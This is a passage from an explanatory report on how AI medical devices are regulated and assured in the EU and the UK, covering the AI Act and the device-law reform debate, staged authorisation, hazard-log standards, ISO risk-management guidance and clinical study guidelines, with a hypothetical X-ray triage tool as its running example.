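If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a particular type and model before 2 August 2028, it can go on selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Suppose the X-ray company starts selling its tool in June 2028 and wants to retrain the AI a year later because accuracy has fallen. If the retraining counts as a significant change, the company must first bring the whole product into line with the AI Act. The rule reasonably protects existing products,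 but it also gives companies a reason to leave the AI unchanged even when its performance is drifting.

To reduce duplication, the Commission can also use implementing acts under the Omnibus to limit the AI Act's application where device law contains similar AI requirements, according to Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. Taylor Wessing notes that manufacturers must prepare to satisfy both laws until the Commission uses that power.

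### The proposal to take devices out

The Commission had already proposed a more thorough solution on 16 December 2025, when it published COM(2025) 1023, a reform of device law as a whole. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that an evaluation had attributed unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks to the existing rules. The reform would ease some of the classification rules for software and remove the five-year limit on certificates.

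The most important change for AI that the Commission proposes is to move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's annex of product laws. Because the MDR is now in Section A, the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to AI devices. After the move, devices could still be classed as high-risk, but only a handful of the Act's provisions would apply to them directly. Requirements on data, logging and human oversight would apply to manufacturers only if the EU wrote them into device law, largely through later legal acts by the Commission.

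During the Omnibus negotiations, Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B. In an April 2026 paper, the Council of the EU (2026) reported that no member state supported such a radical change. It warned that the move would largely exempt sectors such as medical devices from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future and put different products under inconsistent regimes. The final agreement moved only machinery. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes that exception to sustained pressure from Germany and calls the reform of device law "the critical vehicle" for winning a similar result for medical technology.

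#### The case for one layer

MedTech Europe argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance. In its view, a second set of obligations adds complexity and paperwork without raising the standard, and could delay patients' access to new products. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* supported Parliament's version on the grounds that the AI safeguards, including data governance and human oversight, would remain, and specialised notified bodies would check them under device law.

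This argument has some merit, because two laws that describe the same risk process in different words create work for lawyers, and a manufacturer may struggle to tell whether one set of evidence satisfies both. Delay can also harm patients. The Council of the EU's progress report on the reform, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), records that shortages and withdrawals of critical devices followed the introduction of the current device rules.

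But those shortages came before the AI Act's device duties applied, so they are evidence about the burden of device law, not the effect of adding the AI Act. MedTech Europe's May statement includes no estimate of how much delay the Act would add. There is also less duplication than "two layers" suggests, because the same notified body can already check both sets of requirements in one assessment.

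#### The case for two layers

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and inspection companies, fears that AI-specific checks would disappear. In September, its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned of a "Sektor-Exit", in which the whole medical device sector would leave the AI Act under cover of the device reform. The association has an interest in the outcome because some of its members are notified bodies that earn fees from these assessments. An entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), lists the system of independent testing among the things the association wants to protect.

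Health Action International, which does not have that commercial interest, made a similar case against Parliament's earlier plan. Its *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the obligations that give it meaning. The promised replacements would depend on future legal acts and standards whose timing and coverage were not guaranteed, while hospitals were already using the products.

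The timing objection is hard to answer. MedTech Europe and Health Action International disagreed more about whether the safeguards would survive the move than about which safeguards devices need. The machinery deal offers a possible answer because it requires the Commission to write the AI requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. If the device reform set a similar deadline and listed the requirements in the law itself, one layer could protect patients about as well as two, as far as the product is concerned. Without such a commitment, two layers are safer because their requirements are already law.

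Even with a deadline, moving devices to Section B would also remove hospitals' legal duties to oversee and monitor them, unless lawmakers put equivalent duties into device law. Only a few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly to Section B products, and the duties on deployers are not among them. The public debate has mostly been about manufacturers' paperwork, but losing the hospitals' duties could matter more for performance drift.

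### Where the institutions stood in early December 2026

Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform on 3 December. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal, with some changes. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. These accounts suggest that the committee accepted the principle of taking devices out of the direct high-risk regime, but they don't show what conditions it attached.

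The Council's tone had softened since April. Its June progress report recorded that several member states supported a single framework for AI devices, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Some of them wanted to strengthen the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements within device law, which would partly meet Health Action International's objection. The tone may have changed partly because the June report covered only medical devices, whereas the April paper covered every product law in Section A.

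On 8 December the Council adopted its general approach, its position for negotiations with Parliament. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from the same day, welcomed progress on the reform but criticised the member states for lowering the safety requirements for AI. Parliament and the Council therefore both appear to be moving towards one layer of law, but they still have to agree on a text. Until they do, the maker of the X-ray tool has to plan for both laws from 2 August 2028.

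## Staged authorisation and shared responsibility: the United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow the EU directives that the MDR replaced. It has not adopted the MDR or the AI Act, while Northern Ireland applies the EU's device rules. NHS hospitals in England also use safety standards, an evidence framework and purchasing criteria from other national bodies. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare made 44 recommendations for a more coordinated system. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, although much of the detail is still to come.

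### The layers a product meets today

| Layer | Who must act | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device registration | Manufacturer | Evidence that the product meets the law's essential requirements, and an entry on the MHRA's register | Law |
| DCB0129 | Manufacturer | A hazard log and a clinical safety case report for the software | Mandatory standard in England |
| DCB0160 | Hospital or other deployer | The same documents for its own installation | Mandatory standard in England |
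| NICE evidence standards framework | Manufacturer | Evidence of performance and value, depending on the product's tier | Voluntary |
| Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) | Supplier, when the NHS buys | Evidence on safety, data protection, security, interoperability and usability | NHS buyers expect it |

Registration does not mean that the MHRA has tested or approved a product. For most class I devices, the manufacturer itself decides whether the product complies. A device in a higher class needs either a CE mark, which Britain still accepts, or a certificate from an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. According to the MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, manufacturers must document evidence that the product meets the essential requirements for its intended use. Those requirements already cover bias and the risk that a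 model works poorly on new patients. But nobody outside the company has to read the evidence for class I software before it is sold. Britain has no equivalent of the MDR's Rule 11, so some software that would need a notified body in the EU can be class I in Britain.

The two DCB standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. A hospital therefore needs a hazard log for software that only transcribes consultations, even though the MHRA does not regulate such software.

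Under DCB0129, the manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. This officer leads the search for ways in which the software could harm a patient. The company records each hazard in a log, rates its severity and likelihood, and adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. An invented entry for the X-ray tool might look like this:

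| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An X-ray showing lung cancer gets a low score and waits longer than it would have without the tool |
| Possible causes | An untested make of scanner; a threshold set too high |
| Possible harm | A later diagnosis, which could cost the patient's life |
| Initial risk | Major severity, medium likelihood: 3 out of 5 |
| Controls | The software rejects images from untested scanners; the hospital limits how long any X-ray can wait |
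| Remaining risk | Major severity, very low likelihood: 2 out of 5 |

The scores come from a matrix that NHS England publishes with the standards. A score of 5 is unacceptable, and a 3 is tolerable only if reducing the risk further is impractical. The manufacturer then writes a clinical safety case report, in which it argues that the software is safe enough to release and cites the log as evidence.

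DCB0160 requires the hospital to have its own safety officer, log and report. Hospital staff start from the manufacturer's documents and add local hazards, such as a network fault that stops flags from reaching the radiologists' worklist. England already divides safety work between manufacturer and deployer in this way. The likelihood score is the weak point because both sides often have to estimate it by judgment. Unless someone compares the tool's scores with later diagnoses, the hospital may never learn that a "very low" likelihood has become "medium". Version 4.2 of DCB0129 and version 3.2 of DCB0160 date from 2018, before most NHS hospitals used machine learning. NHS England later began reviewing both standards.

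NICE's framework assesses whether a product is worth having. The 2022 version added standards for AI and sorts products into three tiers. Tier A products save money or staff time without directly affecting anyone's health, tier B products help people look after their own health, and tier C products diagnose, treat or guide care. The X-ray tool belongs in tier C, where NICE looks for studies that support the claimed benefits, evidence that the benefits appear in real use, and a plan for measuring changes in performance. Under this framework, a company claiming that its tool leads to earlier cancer diagnoses would have to address LungIMPACT's findings, which registration alone would not require.

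DTAC mostly gathers evidence from the other layers. Its clinical safety questions, for example, ask for the DCB0129 documents. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation complained that regulators coordinate poorly and that NHS purchasing delays promising products.

### What the Commission wants to change

The Commission's central conclusion is that regulation and assurance must become "more proportionate, lifecycle-based and system-wide", according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026). The Commission's main argument is based on the limits of evidence gathered before sale. HTN reports its view that these limits will matter more as products adapt more and depend more on their surroundings. Requiring complete proof at the start may keep out useful products, but accepting less may let in unsafe ones. The Commission would allow limited use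 first and build up evidence from there.

It also wants more regular performance reports from manufacturers and a clear process for reporting when performance gets worse. It would let the MHRA authorise some changes in advance, much as the FDA does. The public would be able to look up safety information about a particular AI device, including adverse incidents. Manufacturers that break the law could face fines.

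The case for reform is probably clearest for self-declared class I devices. The Commission found that many AI products reach the market this way and that little is known about their risks and benefits. It suggests that some of them need outside oversight before use. Reform could also go too far, as Bitkom complains the EU's Rule 11 does. The Commission asks for a proportionate approach to low-risk devices, but the MHRA has yet to decide which devices should qualify.

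### How a product would move along the staged route

The MHRA compares staged authorisation to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. If the X-ray company wants its software to clear normal images without a radiologist, the route might run as follows.

1. **Entry.** The company presents its results on past X-rays, and the MHRA grants a limited authorisation. No rule yet fixes how good those results must be before the software is used on patients.
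2. **Supervised use.** A few hospitals that can show they are ready for AI run the software under tight limits. Radiologists could still read every image, so that they catch the software's mistakes and record them. It is not settled how a hospital would prove its readiness or who would pay for the extra work.
3. **Review.** The MHRA examines the results and decides whether to widen the authorisation, extend the trial period or stop it. There is no agreed pass mark or time limit.
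4. **Fuller authorisation.** More hospitals adopt the software, which now clears images on its own while monitoring continues. Radiologists stop reading the cleared images, so the hospitals lose their easiest way of finding missed cancers.

The second stage could be long. If two hospitals each take 10,000 X-rays a year for family doctors, together they will see about 120 lung cancers in that year. Even if the software wrongly cleared none of these, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%. Showing that the rate was below 0.5% would take about 600 cancers without a miss, and so about 100,000 X-rays, slightly more than LungIMPACT collected from five NHS trusts. A shorter trial period could still reveal gross failures, such as a scanner the software cannot handle, but it would not establish that the miss rate was low enough.

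The legal status of supervised use also needs settling. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, asks in *HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) for more clarity about when AI-related activity counts as research. If supervised use counts, a hospital may need approval from an ethics committee first; otherwise, patients could be the first to encounter a new product, without the protections of a clinical trial.

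### Dividing responsibility by contract

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on hospitals. The Commission recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. For the X-ray tool, the company might promise to announce every new version and report how many images the tool flags at each site, while the hospital might promise to tell the company about new scanners and send back data on which patients turned out to have cancer. HTN reports that one aim is to avoid leaving frontline staff with all the responsibility for a product once it is in use.

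The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety risks in English healthcare, supports sharing responsibility for the safety of AI. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), its interim chief executive says that managing this safety is not one organisation's job and welcomes the Commission's call for clear lines of accountability.

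A contract can be much more specific than a statute, and can even list the makes of scanner in one radiology department. But it works only if the hospital notices a breach and is willing to act on it, and a small hospital may have to accept a large supplier's terms. A contract between a hospital and a company also does not by itself settle who compensates an injured patient. In the call for evidence, 75% of patients and members of the public said that existing liability law was unfit for AI, while 62% of industry respondents said it worked in most cases but had gaps. The Commission asked the Department of Health and Social Care to bring health organisations together to ensure that patients can get redress.

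To help hospitals meet their responsibilities, the department and its counterparts in the rest of the UK would develop an AI readiness toolbox. Providers would use it to assess whether they can deploy a particular product safely. They would also share their methods and in return gain access to a collection of lessons from others. Self-assessment is reasonable for planning a hospital's own work, but less so for deciding whether it can host a product on the staged route, because a hospital keen to have new technology early has a reason to rate itself generously.

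### What the consultation can and cannot support

The Commission's call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN reports that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. Respondents chose to take part, every question was optional, and about two-thirds of the responses came from individuals, so this figure measures neither public opinion nor the safety of the products. The MHRA states that the findings are not conclusions about how well the current system performs. Some respondents did not know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report suspected problems with medicines, also covers devices.

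The breakdown by group is more informative because it depends less on who responded. In each main group, between 58% and 81% thought the safety and performance rules insufficient, so even the manufacturers' side was mostly dissatisfied. But 77% of patients and the public thought the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Healthcare providers leaned towards "restrictive" and healthcare professionals towards "loose". The 73% therefore shows that people with an interest in the subject were dissatisfied, but not that they agreed on whether the rules should be tighter or lighter.

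In addition to this exercise, the Commission used nationally representative polling, and its research partner, the Health Foundation, held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. The polling and workshops are better evidence of public priorities than the exercise, but they still can't show whether staged authorisation would protect patients.

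### What the government has promised

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the government accepted every recommendation. Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) and Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) give the main dates.

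| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | The MHRA opens applications for the third phase of its AI Airlock |
| By December 2026 | The MHRA publishes draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices |
| Spring 2027 | The government publishes a full roadmap for all 44 recommendations |
| During 2027 | The MHRA consults on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them |

"Accepted" means different things for different recommendations. The guidance on changes has a deadline. The Commission recommended that the MHRA introduce staged authorisation, but the government has committed only to exploring it. Until the MHRA has new rules, the X-ray company has to use the existing routes.

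### The AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox in which companies and the MHRA use real products to work through regulatory problems before the agency settles its rules. The pilot finished before the Commission began, and a second phase ran while the Commission worked. The pilot examined false statements by generative AI, how to explain a model's output to clinicians, and monitoring after deployment. One participant, Philips, worked on software that drafts the conclusion of a radiology report, where an invented finding could mislead the next doctor who reads it.

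The Commission drew on both phases. Newton's Tree, a company in the pilot, monitors AI products in NHS hospitals. Its chief executive said in the MHRA's press release that performance can change once a system is in routine use. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells monitoring, but Kopanitsa's study of four hospital systems found the same thing.

A sandbox is good for finding unclear rules and impractical tests, but with only a few volunteer companies it can't show how often products would fail under staged authorisation or whether patients would do better. The third phase will concentrate on post-market surveillance and on managing devices safely throughout their lives, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). That phase could therefore test whether hospitals can supply the data that the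 Commission's plan depends on.

### Whether the NHS and the MHRA can do the work

The Health Foundation was one of the Commission's partners, but its chief executive, Jennifer Dixon, said on the day of publication that the "real test" would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI safely at the scale needed. Healthcare professionals told the Commission that workload already contributes to under-reporting of safety incidents. The trusts in LungIMPACT were already short of capacity for scans, so they may have had few staff to spare for checking an algorithm.

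The Commission responds with the toolbox, clearer contracts, and a limit on early use to hospitals that are ready. This limit should make the first stage safer, but it also weakens the evidence. Hospitals that qualify will tend to have better data, newer equipment and more specialist staff, so good results there may not carry over to hospitals that adopt the product later. Patients at the qualifying hospitals would also get new products first. The foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) asks readers to judge every recommendation by its effect on everyone, including whether it narrows inequalities. By that test, the MHRA should probably include some less well-equipped hospitals, with extra support, before it grants fuller authorisation.

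The MHRA would also have more work, supervising products in their trial period, reviewing some software that companies now declare compliant themselves, analysing regular performance reports and pursuing offenders. Some respondents to the call for evidence already wanted the agency to upgrade its systems. A risk-based approach would reduce the work on low-risk products, but riskier ones would still need close attention for years.

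Cheaper monitoring, such as rechecking a sample of images, may not be enough to catch missed cancers. Suppose that, after fuller authorisation, the X-ray software clears 5,000 images a year at one hospital, and three of them come from patients with lung cancer. If radiologists recheck a random one in 20 of the cleared images, there is only about a one in seven chance that the sample includes any of the three. Comparing all the cleared images with later cancer diagnoses would be much more likely to find them, but the hospital would need linked records and staff with time to check them.

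## Conformity with technical standards

Technical standards turn broad duties, such as a legal duty to control risk or a contractual duty to report problems, into tasks and records. The X-ray company's engineers can use the standards to work out what to do, and the company knows before it starts what an assessor will look for. The assessor may struggle to decide whether the company has reduced risk "as far as possible", but can easily check whether it has listed the hazards, set a limit for each level of harm and tested each safeguard.

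In the EU, the Commission can ask the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write a standard in support of a particular law. If the Commission approves the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers that rely on a cited standard, known as a harmonised standard, automatically count as complying with the corresponding legislation, as the Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. A manufacturer can still prove compliance in another way, but it must then persuade the assessor that its own method is good enough.

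### Four standards for medical software

Most makers of medical software work with four standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

| Standard | Function | What the X-ray company would do |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Quality management | Control its design records, suppliers, complaints and corrections |
| ISO 14971 | Risk management | Identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and keep checking after sale |
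| IEC 62304 | Software life cycle | Plan, build, test and maintain the software, with more work if a failure could cause serious injury |
| IEC 82304-1 | Safety of health software as a product | Define what users need, validate the finished product against it, and supply instructions |

The legal status of these standards varies. Since February 2026 the FDA's own quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, which makes a nominally voluntary standard effectively law in the United States. The FDA also recognises IEC 62304. In Europe, IEC 62304 was a harmonised standard under the old device directive, and Cepeda-Zapata, Loughran and colleagues expect it to gain the same status under the MDR by May 2028 (*A Review of AI Life Cycle-related Standards*).

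IEC 62304 suits software whose behaviour programmers specify in code. A trained model gets much of its behaviour from data, so it may miss a cancer because nobody collected the relevant images. Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues add that data scientists often work without an explicit development process or controlled documents. They propose combining IEC 62304 with ISO/IEC 5338, a general standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

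Critics also complain that these standards certify how a company works more than how well its product performs. Health Education England, which then oversaw NHS staff training, interviewed people about confidence in AI. Interviewees thought healthcare workers often take regulatory approval as proof that a product works in real clinics. But Health Education England warned that, in practice, compliance with UK device law concentrates on quality systems for recording design decisions and testing.

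The criticism is largely fair. A company could follow all four standards and still sell a mediocre tool if it set a low enough target. But no single target could suit both a cancer triage tool and a heart monitor, and with good records a company can at least trace a failure back to the training images. IEC committees have also been working on standards that come closer to addressing performance, including one on methods for technical verification and validation.

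### Guidance on machine learning risks

ISO 14971 sets out a risk management process for every kind of medical device, so it gives little help with the ways a trained model can fail. In 2023 BSI, Britain's national standards body, and the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published BS/AAMI 34971 to address this. The guide, BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), keeps the same process and adds examples of hazards and possible controls for problems such as poor data, bias and health inequity.

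The main argument for the guide is that a company can't manage a risk it has not thought of. Engineers usually identify hazards partly from experience with similar devices, and they may lack that experience with machine learning. The guide contains only recommendations, not requirements, so a company can't be certified against it. According to AAMI (2023), however, the FDA had recognised the 2022 report on which the guide is based as appropriate for meeting US device requirements.

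BSI said in *How to tackle hazards in AI medical devices using BS AAMI 34971* (2023) that it had always hoped BS AAMI 34971 would become the basis of international guidance. This happened in June 2026, when ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026). The new document has 15 rows of worked hazards, many more than its predecessor, according to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by NSF, a certification and consulting organisation. It distinguishes planned retraining from continuous learning because the two carry different risks. It does not apply to devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

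The final draft, which ISO (2026) put to a vote in February, also covers who should do the work. The team should include people who understand machine learning, software testing and usability, and someone who knows the clinical workflow. The team should set the acceptance criteria for the device at the start, because people who have already seen the test results may be tempted to choose criteria that the device meets.

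### One hazard from start to finish

Suppose the X-ray tool often misses lung cancer in people whose lungs are scarred by old tuberculosis, because its training data include very few such people. ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The table follows this hazard through the process, using invented figures.

| Step | Entry for the X-ray tool |
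|---|---|
| Hazard: a potential source of harm | The model gives low scores to cancers in scarred lungs |
| Hazardous situation: circumstances that expose someone to the hazard | A patient with scarred lungs and cancer has an X-ray, which the tool leaves at the back of a long queue |
| Harm: injury or damage to health | The cancer spreads before treatment starts and shortens the patient's life |
| Estimated risk | One seriously harmed patient per 100,000 X-rays |
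| Control | Retraining, an automatic limit on waiting, and a warning in the instructions |
| Residual risk: what remains after control | About one seriously harmed patient per 1.25 million X-rays |

An engineer working from ISO 14971 alone might list only hazards such as a software crash or a mix-up between two patients. BS/AAMI 34971 and its ISO successor also draw attention to the training data and to bias, which ISO defines as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people compared with others. The team then has to ask which patients are rare in the data, and a chest physician would probably think of those with scarred lungs sooner than a programmer would.

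**Estimating the risk.** Among 100,000 X-rays, 600 show lung cancer, and 60 of those cancers are in people with scarred lungs. The tool flags 30 of these 60, a sensitivity of 50%, and 510 of the other 540. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, so the low sensitivity in people with scarred lungs can't be seen from the overall figure.

The company also needs to know how often a missed flag leads to serious harm. A radiologist still reads every image, so usually the patient just waits longer. If one in 30 of these delays causes serious harm, the 30 missed cancers per 100,000 X-rays lead to one seriously harmed patient. The one in 30 is the weakest figure in the calculation, because testing the model on stored images can show how many cancers it misses but not what a delay does to a patient.

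To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares its estimate with the limit in its risk management plan. ISO 14971 requires the company to have criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the numbers. If the limit for serious harm is one patient per million X-rays, the tool's estimated risk is ten times the limit. Another company could choose a looser limit and still follow the standard, although a regulator or notified body might object.

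**Controlling the risk.** ISO 14971 puts safer design first, protective measures second and information for users last.

1. The company collects more X-rays of scarred lungs and retrains the model. Sensitivity in this group rises from 50% to 80%, so the tool misses 12 of the 60 cancers instead of 30.
2. The software automatically moves any unread X-ray to the front of the queue after two days. Shorter delays do less damage, so the company now estimates that one in 150 causes serious harm.
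3. The instructions warn that the tool is less accurate in scarred lungs and that an image without a flag may still show cancer. The company assumes no reduction in risk from this, since busy staff may not read it.

The company must check the risk that remains after the controls are applied. If 12 cancers are missed per 100,000 X-rays and one miss in 150 causes serious harm, 0.08 patients are seriously harmed per 100,000 X-rays, or about one in 1.25 million, which is within the limit. The company must also check that the controls have not created new risks, for example by making the retrained model less accurate for all other patients.

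The result depends heavily on how well the company has measured the 80%. If it tested the retrained model on 100 cancers in scarred lungs and the model caught 80, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 71%. The residual risk would then be about one in 860,000, which is over the limit. Finding 100 such cancers would take about 167,000 ordinary X-rays, so the company would have to search hospital archives for them.

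NSF complains that ISO/TS 24971-2 names problems such as sample size and drift detection but rarely explains how to measure them. NSF considers this arguably appropriate for a document that has to cover many different devices. But the manufacturer still has to find the statistical methods elsewhere, and an assessor who checks only that the risk file has an entry for bias will not notice if those methods are missing.

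Comparing total benefit with total risk can also hide who bears the risk. The tool might get many patients faster reports while people with scarred lungs wait longer than they would without it. The company should therefore also compare benefit and risk within that group.

According to NSF, manufacturers should now define in their risk management plans what would trigger retraining after sale and when they would return to an earlier version. For the X-ray tool, a sensible trigger would be a fall in sensitivity among people with scarred lungs, provided hospitals send their diagnoses back to the manufacturer.

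### Certifying the organisation or the product

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires the organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and review its own performance. An outside auditor can then certify the organisation, whether it is a developer or a hospital. 24x7, a trade magazine, reported that the imaging software company Subtle Medical had earned one of the first accredited certificates. A healthcare provider, Emirates Health Services, gained certification in April 2024, according to FM Business Daily's *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification training* (2025).

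The certificate is useful evidence that somebody in the organisation is responsible for AI, but a hospital cannot use it to judge the sensitivity of a particular product. ISO's general AI standards also define risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which would include losing a large customer. A company still needs ISO 14971 to deal with harm to patients.

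Emirates Health Services was certified before ISO/IEC 42006 set requirements for auditors in 2025. National bodies check certifiers through accreditation, and BSI later gained UK accreditation for this type of certification, in November 2025, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025).

BS 30440 is the closest of these documents to an answer to the complaint about process and performance, because it deals with an individual healthcare product. BSI (2023) lists clinical benefit, standards of performance, safe integration into clinical work and fair outcomes among its requirements. It divides a product's life into five phases. For the X-ray tool, they might look like this:

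| Phase | Typical work |
|---|---|
| Inception | Establish which patients and staff need the tool, and what benefit it should bring |
| Development | Collect suitable images, train the model and document the choices |
| Validation | Test whether the tool performs well enough for its intended patients |
| Deployment | Fit the tool into the radiology department and train its staff |
| Monitoring | Check that performance and benefit last |

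Certification starts with a self-assessment, in which the developer compares its current practice with each of the 18 criteria, lists the gaps and plans how to close them. It then gathers evidence while it develops the product, ideally with help from its own quality staff. Finally, an external auditor checks the evidence against each clause. Sujan and colleagues expect much of this evidence to be useful for regulatory approval too, which would reduce the extra work.

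Sujan and colleagues mention no minimum sensitivity or other numerical pass mark, so a certificate would still depend on the auditor's judgment of what is sufficient. They also acknowledge that a supplier whose product is built on somebody else's general-purpose model would not comply if it couldn't explain where the model came from, unless it could design an "assurance wrapper" around the model. The standard includes no method for designing one.

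Demand for certification is also uncertain. The 2023 edition was still current in early December 2026, but no manufacturer appears to have announced a certificate under it. If no supplier can offer a certificate, hospitals have little reason to insist on one, which leaves suppliers with little reason to pay for an audit.

### European standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. The status in the table comes mainly from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from a Luxembourg government website.

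| Subject | Standard | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data quality and bias | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Drafts |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229, in three parts | Drafts |
| Accuracy of systems that analyse images | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |

EN 18286 has since become a harmonised standard, effective 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), so the X-ray company would use it alongside ISO 13485 and have to work out for itself where the two overlap. If the EU moves medical devices out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, these standards will matter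 to device makers only as far as device law adopts the same requirements.

Slow progress on the standards is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, according to a timeline published by the Council of the EU. The deadline then moved to August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, went out for comment only in May 2026.

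The standards bodies have responded by shortening the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a draft can skip its final vote if the public enquiry goes well, and describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. It should save time, but any comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. A standard could therefore be published with a serious gap that a hospital or patient group had already pointed out.

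That makes it more important to know who writes the first version. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that CEN and CENELEC had not released minutes or a list of participants, and that confidentiality rules bound participants. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that transparency is a principle of the organisations' code of conduct, which all participants must respect. CEN and CENELEC point out that the enquiry is open to stakeholders, and they have set up a group to widen participation.

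An open enquiry lets outsiders see a draft, but they still can't find out whose interests shaped it. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman took up the issue and asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Paying to read the rules

Most of these documents cost money. BSI sells BS/AAMI 34971 for £232, or £116 at a reduced rate, and ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/TS 24971-2. New Zealand's standards body sells the 34-page BS 30440, BSI's *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023), for NZ$538.

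Standards bodies usually reply that sales fund their work and keep it independent of governments and sponsors. The price of a standard is tiny compared with a manufacturer's cost of developing a device, but it is a greater obstacle for people who want to check what a certificate means. Cepeda-Zapata and colleagues had to exclude from their review any standard they could not access. Of the 20 they included, only 8 were free, and they got the other 12 through their institution's subscriptions.

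The EU's Court of Justice has weakened the case for charging for standards that have legal effect. In March 2024, in a dispute mainly about toy safety, it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The ruling should help anyone who wants to read EN 18286, but it does not cover BS 30440, which has no such status in EU law. BSI's intended users for BS 30440 include patient advocacy groups, which are among those least able to pay for it.

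## Clinical studies and reporting guidelines

Clinical researchers publish their guidelines in medical journals, and most of the guidelines are free to read. The researchers' approach to assurance comes from medicine's experience with drugs. Even a well-manufactured drug may not help patients, so regulators expect trials in people. On this view, a hospital should trust an AI system once researchers have tested it in patients and reported their studies fully enough for outsiders to check.

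LungIMPACT supports this view. No audit of qXR's manufacturer could have shown that reordering the queue would not bring cancer diagnoses forward.

An AI system is more like an operation than a drug in that its effect depends on who uses it and what they do next. Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026), in *From scanner to scalpel*, therefore adapt IDEAL, a framework for evaluating new surgical procedures in stages. They point out that a model trained on millions of past cases can still have no evidence from live use, so the size of its training set is a poor guide to how well tested it is.

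### From stored X-rays to a randomised trial

The hypothetical X-ray tool would go through four main kinds of study.

| Study | Question | Guideline for reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Can the software pick out cancers on stored X-rays? | TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI |
| Silent trial | Does it still work on new X-rays in a real hospital's systems? | Usually STARD-AI |
| Early live study | Can staff use it safely, and do they act on it? | DECIDE-AI |
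| Randomised trial | Do patients do better than they would without it? | SPIRIT-AI for the plan, CONSORT-AI for the results |

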